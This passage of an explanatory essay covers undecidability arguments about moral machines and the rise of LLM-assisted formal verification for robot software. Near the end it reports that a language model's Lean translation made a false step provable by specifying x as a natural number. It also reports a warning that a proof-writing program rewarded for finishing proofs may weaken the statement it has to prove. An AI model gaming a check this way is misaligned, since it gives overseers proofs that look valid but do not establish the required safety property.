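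The halting problem does not imply that any particular drone will reason forever. Programmers can make sure that it stops, for example by giving it ten seconds and having it hold fire if it has not reached a conclusion by then. We can tell that this program finishes without a general solution to the halting problem, though the halting problem does not address whether holding fire is right. Passamonti allowed that machines with written rules may be different, but Turing's theorem applies to programs however people produced them. If it disqualified learned morality, it would also disqualify the hospital robots' codes.

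A related argument uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. If being moral is such a property, no program can determine for every machine whether it is moral. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) found that Rice's theorem cannot settle this in general, so the decision may still be possible. One difficulty in applying the theorem to machines is that the same program might be harmless in a toy and dangerous in a forklift truck, so its computations alone do not determine whether the machine is safe.

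People would do better than machines in the railway case only if they could solve problems that no program can. Englert and colleagues included a version in which a person checks the code by hand, and deliberately left open whether that person can always choose correctly. Slashdot's headline, *Halting Problem Proves That Lethal Robots Cannot Correctly Decide To Kill Humans*, leaves out the crucial word "always", but the summary notes that if the brain is a Turing machine, people cannot always decide the case either.

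Fox gave a reason to think that this condition holds in the relevant sense. According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. Brains are physical systems, so if the thesis is true, no human guard is always right about the engineer. The thesis is not a theorem and could be false. But anyone who believes that human insight can go further than a Turing machine needs an example. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's claim, which suggests that human insight is limited too.

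### Cheaper proofs

In 2014, requiring a computer-checkable proof would have kept most products off the market. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to prove that it does exactly what its specification requires.

Language models have since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs and show that none of them crashes on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than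 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, reliable proof checker will reject it and the model can try again.

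Anthropic's proofs used a model of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. A week later, Leip (2026) presented a proof about the entire run of an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. x86 is harder to model but much more common. For a regulator, this makes the third recommendation realistic for at least some robot software, and a cautious checker would reject fewer harmless programs.

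Making proofs easier to produce does not change the theorem, so some harmless programs will still have no proof that they are harmless. It also will not correct an outdated map, and a proof finished at the factory will not speed up a slow deontic prover while the robot is working.

They also leave open whether someone has proved the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a language model that had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model specified that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of a program's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

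A drone's specification could contain the same fault. Suppose it requires the drone to spare every building that the map labels both "hospital" and "protected", but the map allows only one label per building. No building meets the condition, so every drone complies, including one that bombs hospitals. A proof checker would accept a proof that the drone complies, and only a person who compared the specification with the law would notice the fault. Tolmach and Klaus warned that a program rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove in this way.

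Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommended that people stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties they have proved. A proof that a care robot's software never crashes does not cover when the robot opens the curtains. Keles also doubted that everything has a property to prove, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which has guidelines and tastes but no formula. Much of what people want from a care robot, such as tact, is also more a matter of guidelines and taste than of formulas.

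The trolley heading for the children raises a different problem, because engineers would have to decide which rule they wanted the robot to follow. Both possible rules are easy to write, and engineers could now prove with little effort that a robot always diverts the trolley towards the workmen, or that it never does.
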